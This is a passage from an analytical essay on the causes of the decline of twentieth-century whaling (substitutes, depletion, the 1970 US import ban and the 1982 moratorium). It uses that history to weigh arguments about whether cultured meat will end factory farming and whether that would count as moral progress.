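Messinger and Trembath's best evidence comes from the 1971 meeting of the National Lubricating Grease Institute, an American trade body. P. F. Thompson, who had worked on lubricant additives for twenty years, reported that new products matched sperm oil in performance for the price and that factories were already using most of them. Another speaker said the replacements were as good as sperm oil or better, but a third thought relatively few would match all of its qualities. Messinger and Trembath point out that Congress passed its two laws only after this meeting.

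On 24 November 1970 Interior Secretary Walter Hickel announced that he was putting eight whale species, including the sperm whale, on the endangered list and banning imports of their products. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Hickel Bans Imports of Products from Eight Endangered Species of Whales* (1970) says that the United States then used about 30 percent of the world's whale products, and that "certain interests" had asked him to leave out the fin, sei and sperm whales. NOAA Fisheries' *Sperm Whale Listing Under the ESA* (1970) dates the published rule to 2 December. Importers who could show hardship might get a permit for up to twelve months. By the time of the 1971 meeting, American lubricant makers knew that they were losing their supply of sperm oil. Their reports leave out the government's action and cannot show that substitutes came before regulation.

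The dates do not prove Conway right either. If factories were using most of the replacements in 1971, chemists had probably started work on some of them before the listing. In November, Hickel urged industry to develop substitutes, which implies that it still needed them. But three weeks later, in an article that the Animal Welfare Institute's *AWI Urges Moratorium on Killing of Whales* (1971) quotes, he wrote that other materials could already replace every whale product except the meat, "even the sperm oil so prized in industry". He had reason to exaggerate because he was defending a controversial decision, but he evidently expected industry to cope. The correction therefore does not undermine Messinger and Trembath's more modest point that governments find it easier to ban things they expect to be able to replace.

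A known substitute did little by itself to end sperm whaling. In the 1939 patents, Herschel Smith of Gulf Oil reported that treating sperm oil with sulphur made it a better additive for engine parts under high pressure, and that artificial oils with a similar chemical structure would also work. Yet whalers killed more than 8,000 sperm whales in 1950 alone. In 1972 a Chevron chemist who reviewed the patents thought that replacing sperm oil depended "more on economic factors than synthetic difficulties". The import ban had just changed those factors by removing sperm oil as an option for American manufacturers, whatever its price.

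All this concerns sperm whales, only about a quarter of the century's catch. Most of the others were baleen whales, whose oil went largely into soap and margarine. Substitutes for this oil did arrive before any effective law. Schneider and Pearce note that by the 1960s manufacturers were increasingly using palm, soya and coconut oil instead. This is probably the strongest case for substitution in the twentieth century, though it depended more on plantations than on petroleum. Its effect on whaling is also uncertain, since Schneider and Pearce did not find substitute prices among the main influences on the catch. Cheap vegetable oil probably did more to make whale oil easy to give up than to put whalers out of business.

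### The campaign and the ban

Whales had almost no public defenders in 1850, but by 1971 they had organisations and supporters in government, and a recording of their songs had become a hit. The Animal Welfare Institute and two allied groups were calling for a worldwide halt to whaling for at least ten years and asking supporters to write to the secretary of state. At a teachers' convention in Washington, the Institute played visitors humpback whale songs that the biologist Roger Payne had recorded underwater. Audiences were also hearing the songs at folk concerts and at the New York Philharmonic. Later in the decade, Greenpeace activists took small boats between the whales and the harpoon guns.

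The early campaign mainly argued that whole species were about to disappear, though its leaflets also described whales as intelligent and gentle. Hickel gave the threat of extinction as the reason for his import ban. A person can oppose extinction without thinking it wrong to kill a whale, and Hickel said he would take species off the list once they were no longer heading for extinction.

In 1979 Australia, which had once hunted whales on a large scale, declared that many people regarded killing such intelligent animals as "inconsistent with the ideals of mankind" and that the killing had no valid economic purpose. *Whales*, an essay on whales' right to life, quotes the declaration. The lack of an economic purpose must have made the moral objection easier to act on.

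Campaigners sometimes failed when the action they wanted was expensive. An American law of 1971 allowed the president to block fish imports from countries that undermined conservation agreements, and the minke catch of 1973–74 was an obvious case for using it. President Ford declined to do so in January 1975, citing some progress at the Commission and the cost to American consumers of losing Japanese fish, about 11 percent of the US supply.

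The campaign succeeded because conservation groups encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join the Commission, where they could outvote the whaling nations. Fewer than twenty governments had signed the original agreement, and Davis and colleagues put the membership at 36 by the time of the ban. In 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling from 1986. Resilience argues that nobody can measure how much of this was due to activism, but that the vote would have been less likely without it. That seems right, since the Commission had spent decades setting quotas too high to protect the whales when its members were whaling nations.

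The scope of the ban is further evidence that depletion and substitutes do not fully explain the end of whaling. It covered every species in every ocean, including minkes, which were not endangered when Davis and colleagues reviewed the hunt in the 1990s. Uncertainty about whale numbers might justify a temporary halt on all species, but it does less to explain why the halt has lasted for forty years, during which some populations have grown a great deal. According to Chemistry World, there are about 135,000 humpbacks worldwide today, up from fewer than 5,000 at their lowest point. The Commission's records show no catches of blue or right whales since the moratorium began (Our World in Data, 2026).

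Depletion therefore probably explains most of the fall in catches before the 1970s, while vegetable oils and synthetic lubricants meant that most countries could give up their remaining whaling at little cost. The law then stopped most of the hunting that continued, and public opposition to killing whales helps to explain why countries did not resume it as whale populations recovered.

The ban has never been complete. It exempted Indigenous subsistence hunts, and Norway used its right to object. *Sink or Swim* (2009), a report by the conservation groups WWF and WDCS, counted more than 31,000 whales killed for commercial purposes between 1986 and 2009. The total included Japan's catch, which Japan described as scientific research, and Iceland's, which had resumed in 2003. Observers had long suspected that whaling in these countries would be unprofitable without government subsidies. Japan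 left the Commission in 2019 and resumed openly commercial whaling. The remaining hunters mostly sell meat, the one whale product for which Hickel had not claimed a substitute.

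## What the case shows about cultured meat and moral progress

Paul Shapiro, one of the best-known advocates of cultured meat, worked for the Humane Society of the United States for thirteen years before moving into food technology. He cited the history of whaling as part of his reason for the move. "Horses weren't liberated from labor by humane sentiment; Henry Ford liberated them," he said in Animal People Forum's *Is Clean Meat the Animals’ Best Hope?*, and kerosene likewise "helped render whale oil obsolete". The *Writings* page of his website lists other replacements, including metal pens for goose quills, Bakelite for ivory billiard balls, the telegraph for carrier pigeons, and engineered insulin for insulin from pigs and cattle.

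Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. When a whole industry that used animals has ended, the cause has nearly always been a technology that made the animals unnecessary.
2. Moral argument has never ended such an industry by itself.
3. Cultured meat could make farmed animals unnecessary if it tasted as good as ordinary meat and cost no more.
4. People who want to end livestock farming should therefore put much of their effort into cultured meat and similar products.

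Shapiro does not treat cultured meat's success as certain. In Splice Today's *Can Technology Liberate Animals?* (2020), he called a competitive price "still pretty far off" and granted that technology had also made many animals' lives worse, citing factory farming. He first told the interviewer that no category of animal exploitation "was ended by humane sentiment", then made the weaker claim that technology was "nearly always" the cause, and not moral arguments "alone". The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because few large changes have a single cause, and kerosene alone did not end whaling either.

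### Whether technology frees the animals

The stronger version is false. The British Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835 and fur farming in 2000, largely because people thought them cruel. Those were small trades, and Shapiro could fairly reply that livestock farming is a different kind of target. The ban on commercial whaling is a bigger problem for him. Substitutes and scarcity had already weakened the industry, but they do not explain why the ban also covered plentiful species or why most countries still follow it. Dello-Iacovo observes that when countries criticise one another's treatment of animals, as Western countries do over dog meat, the criticism usually has little effect. He gives the whaling moratorium as perhaps the most notable exception.

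Several items on Shapiro's list are also weaker examples than they seem, because a technology replaced one use of an animal and left the others. Bakelite took over the market for billiard balls, yet poachers were still killing elephants for ivory on a huge scale in the 1980s, and governments banned the international trade in 1989. Drug makers took insulin from pigs and cattle that were already being slaughtered for meat, so engineered insulin probably spared few animals. Geese no longer supply quills, but farmers still raise them for meat and down. Horses are his best example, since engines replaced them in most of their work. Whales are closer to the elephant case, because manufacturers turned whale oil into margarine after it was no longer used in lamps.

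### Why the route might matter

Some of the more careful doubts about Shapiro's strategy come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Cultured meat has many supporters in the movement. In a 2022 essay for Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new groups, Michael Dello-Iacovo asks whether the way animal farming ends matters for the distant future. It could end mainly through social change, as people come to think it wrong, or mainly through technology, as they find something they would rather buy.

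He offers a rough test for telling the two apart, which is to consider whether halving the social effort behind a change or halving the technological effort would be more likely to prevent it. By this test, the American whaling decline was technological, because there was almost no social effort to remove. The moratorium gives a different result, because with a campaign half the size it might well have failed. It needed a three-quarters majority and passed by 25 votes to 7, so two countries changing sides would have defeated it.

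Dello-Iacovo thinks animal farming is currently on the technological route. In 2018 Gallup found that 5 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian, about the same as in 1999, while companies making plant-based and cultured products had grown quickly. Opposition to animal farming is common in some polls but seems weak. In one poll, 47 percent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but when Rethink Priorities, a research group, included the moral case for a ban in the question, support was 20 percent in one study and 16 percent in another. It fell to 8 percent among people who expected to have to explain their answer.

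He still leans slightly towards social change as the better route. He is cautious about technology partly because of York's work on whaling and findings that electronic storage cut office paper use less than expected. His other reasons concern what people would learn from a technological victory.

Companies promise cultured meat that is better than ordinary meat in taste, price and health. If ending factory farming takes such a product, people who face a later moral problem may wait for an equally painless solution before they act. Dello-Iacovo raises this worry only as a possibility, without direct evidence. Shapiro does cite the whale story to explain why he moved away from conventional advocacy, which is a small piece of evidence that people draw strategic lessons from such precedents.

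A second worry is that people who give up meat because of its price or its effect on health may go back when prices or medical advice change. In survey figures that Dello-Iacovo cites, 68 percent of current vegetarians and vegans gave animal protection as a motive, compared with 27 percent of former ones. These figures fit his view but do not establish it, because people who stay vegetarian for years may pick up ethical reasons later. He also notes the counterargument that societies can repeal a law but rarely forget a technology.

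Whaling is better evidence than the survey that people can return to a practice after a substitute replaces it. Lamps continued to burn kerosene, but when margarine makers wanted whale oil, there was no settled opinion against killing whales to stop them.

Dello-Iacovo also expects social change to spread further. People who close farms because they think animal suffering matters may go on to care about wild animals, or about artificial minds if those turn out to be sentient. People who merely switch to a cheaper burger have no particular reason to do so. He allows that a campaign built on leaving animals alone could backfire by making people less willing to help wild animals that are starving or diseased. The history of whaling supports his hope only modestly. Factory farming expanded while the public was turning against whaling, and campaigners had presented whales as exceptionally intelligent,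 a reason for concern that need not extend to chickens.

### Uses that cheap meat would leave alone

Fai (2022) took these worries further in *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming*, arguing that humanity probably has only one chance to abolish factory farming for food on moral grounds, and will lose it if a substitute replaces the farms first. A later ban would require no sacrifice and might give people a false sense of their own progress. Horses are again an example, because cars replaced most of their work but did not end the idea that humans may breed and use animals as they like. People still use horses for racing, gambling and tourism.

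Farmers also raise animals for fur, pigments, medicines, laboratory experiments and the pet trade, and cultured meat would replace none of these. Fai imagines that by 2030 cheap cultured meat has ended farming for food, while a new industry farms a billion insects to make semiconductors. Advocates might think the problem nearly solved and overlook a new use of animals that later outgrows farming for food. The insect example is fanciful, but something similar happened in whaling, when manufacturers began using whale oil in margarine after kerosene had largely replaced it in lamps.

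Readers of the post raised two good objections. Tobias Baumann distinguished between abolishing factory farms and changing how people regard animals, and asked why the second could not follow the first. Tejas Subramaniam suggested that people fit their moral views to their habits, so those who eat meat find reasons to think it acceptable. If a substitute replaced most of the meat they eat, they would have less to defend and might judge animals more fairly. Fai found this persuasive and revised the post's conclusion to say that advocates should speed up the substitutes, then begin arguing in earnest once consumption of animal products has fallen to about a fifth of its present level.

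Psychological research gives some support to Subramaniam's suggestion. Dello-Iacovo cites experiments from 2011 in which eating animal products led people to think animals had less of a mind. But he also cites a Sentience Institute study in which learning about animal-free food technology seemed to weaken opposition to animal farming. The results are compatible, because hearing about a future substitute differs from having switched to it.

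Many of the countries that voted for the moratorium had no whaling to give up, which also fits the suggestion that giving up a product may make it easier to sympathise with the animal. The timing is less encouraging, because whale oil had lost most of its American market about a century before a large public campaign for whales appeared. Even after people give up a product, somebody still has to argue for protecting the animal.

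### How meat differs from lamp oil

The lamp trade was an unusually easy market for a substitute. Petroleum soon undercut whale oil, whereas cultured meat still costs more than the meat it would replace. Companies have learned to grow animal cells without serum from cattle blood, but producing meat by the tonne is a separate problem. At current yields, making about 0.3 percent of the meat the world is likely to produce in 2030 would require roughly 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's present capacity in bioreactors, the tanks used to grow cells. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a review of the AI tools available to cultured meat companies in April 2026, notes "considerable disagreement about when, if ever" cultured meat will displace conventional meat.

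Livestock farming is also a tougher competitor than American whaling was. American whalers faced rising costs, whereas livestock farmers have cut theirs over the past several decades. Norwegian whalers also found cheaper methods, and their catches grew despite competition from petroleum.

Cultured meat should in principle have one lasting advantage, because animals use much of their feed to move, keep warm and grow bones. That waste is much larger in cattle than in chickens, so substitutes may be able to compete with beef first. But Shapiro himself points out that replacing every burger and glass of milk in the United States would affect less than 1 percent of the country's farmed animals. Nearly all the rest are birds and fish.

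Buyers may also resist a cheaper product. People who bought kerosene wanted light and could see how well a lamp burned, but many people care where their meat comes from. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, cites surveys in which most people in the United States and Britain would try cultured meat but only about 13 percent would prefer it. The essay also points out that people often distrust a technology until they have used it.

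*A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change* (Richardson, 2026) describes a test of behaviour in which a student dining hall served plant-based beef from Impossible Foods at the same price as ordinary beef, cooked and presented in the same way. Students ate only slightly less beef. Richardson concludes that advocates who focus only on price, taste and convenience overlook food culture, which changes over generations. Some students may have noticed a difference in taste, and one dining hall is weak evidence about a whole society. But the whaling countries give Richardson's conclusion some support, since they still hunt whales mainly for meat.

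Substitutes do better when consumers don't notice the ingredient being replaced. Margarine makers moved from whale oil to palm and soya oil without having to persuade the people who ate it. Shapiro gives the modern example of rennet, the enzyme that curdles milk for cheese. It once came from calves' stomachs, but nearly all hard cheese sold in the United States now contains a version made with synthetic biology. Cultured meat might start similarly in sausages and ready meals, where shoppers look less closely at each ingredient than they would at a steak.

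The law favoured the substitutes for whale products, but laws on cultured meat are more divided. The alcohol tax helped kerosene, and the American import ban of 1970 helped the replacements for sperm oil. Singapore was the first country to approve cultured meat for sale, in 2020, and American regulators cleared their first products in 2023. But cultured meat cannot displace conventional meat where its sale is banned, even if it is cheaper. By March 2026, seven American states had banned or suspended its sale or manufacture, and Italy and Hungary had also banned it.

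Demand for meat is also still growing. Richardson cites a Rethink Priorities projection that the number of farmed animals alive at any time, including invertebrates, could as much as double between 2023 and 2033, mostly because people in poorer countries are eating more meat. Even if cultured meat gains a large market, there could still be more animals on farms than there are today.

### Whether a cheap substitute is enough

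In March 2026 effective altruists argued about a version of this question in which the technical problems are solved. In *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to debate whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) that goes well for humans will "probably" (a 70 percent chance) go well for animals. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Much of the argument was about whether factory farming would end if AI solved the remaining problems of cultured meat, which it might do within a few years.

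Richardson's contribution, which does not mention whaling, is pessimistic for the food-culture reasons already described, and adds that attitudes may need to change before powerful AI arrives. Such AI could lock in present values, for instance by helping an authoritarian government stay in power indefinitely. It could also lengthen lives so much that people who remember "real" meat from childhood are never replaced by a generation that prefers cultured meat. Richardson still wants work on cultured meat to continue, and sees promise in luxuries such as foie gras and in burgers that mix plants with meat.

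Dickens (2026) argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligent AI will transform the world so thoroughly, with digital minds and self-replicating space probes, that forecasts about shoppers and farms will no longer apply. If he is right, the history of consumer goods, including whale oil, is not much of a guide.

If a world of ordinary human shoppers lasts a while, the hardest problem is price. AI that makes cultured meat cheap would probably make it cheaper to raise animals too. If AI also made people very rich, they could ignore a small price difference and buy whichever meat they liked better. The price pressure that helped petroleum replace whale oil would then be weak, and existing preferences would matter more.

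Bentham's Bulldog gives cultured meat an 80 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 70 percent chance of displacing factory farming, for a 56 percent chance of both. Both estimates are guesses, but the calculation allows for the possibility that cultured meat works and factory farming continues anyway. Bollard (2025), who writes about farm animal welfare for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes a similar middle position in *Not inevitable, not impossible*. He thinks the end of factory farming is neither assured nor out of reach.

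### Whether it counts as moral progress

Historians have had a similar argument about slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because industrialisation had made it unprofitable. Dello-Iacovo thinks this view is less popular today and gives some reasons. The historian Seymour Drescher found that the number of slaves and the output of each were still rising when Britain abolished slavery, and that abolition cost the country about 5 percent of its GDP. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without the early Quaker campaigners. He adds that farms in the American South did not mechanise until the twentieth century, long after abolition there. Bentham's Bulldog, citing MacAskill's book, reports that the British government spent about 40 percent of its annual budget compensating slave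 owners, and then pressed other European countries to follow.

This is strong evidence against the idea that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable. It is weaker evidence against the idea that industrial growth produced many people who did not depend on slavery and were therefore freer to oppose it. Economic change would then have worked through moral opinion, not in place of it. Schneider and Pearce make a similar argument when they suggest that richer societies came to prefer whales alive. Abolition does show that a moral movement can end a profitable industry, which the decline of American whaling does not. But slaves could rebel, escape and publish their own accounts, and farmed animals can do nothing comparable.

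Suppose cultured meat ends animal farming but nobody changes their mind about animals. If moral progress means that fewer beings suffer, this would be one of the largest steps ever taken, and the buyers' indifference would leave the animals no worse off. But it would not count as moral progress if the term means that people have come to see or respond to a wrong. Baumann's distinction between ending the farms and changing attitudes allows both answers, and much of the disagreement goes away once people say which definition they are using.

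The distinction matters in practice because attitudes affect what happens when the old practice becomes profitable again. *Horses and cars parable*, an online essay responding to the comparison with cars, argues that technology is neutral and that people can put the same tools to worse uses unless their ethics improve. Petroleum is a good example, since it replaced whale oil in lamps but later fuelled whaling ships.

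Public opposition to whaling has lasted since 1986, but it has not been seriously tested, because most countries have little to gain from hunting whales. Nobody knows how firm that opposition would be if chemists found another use for whales as valuable as margarine was.
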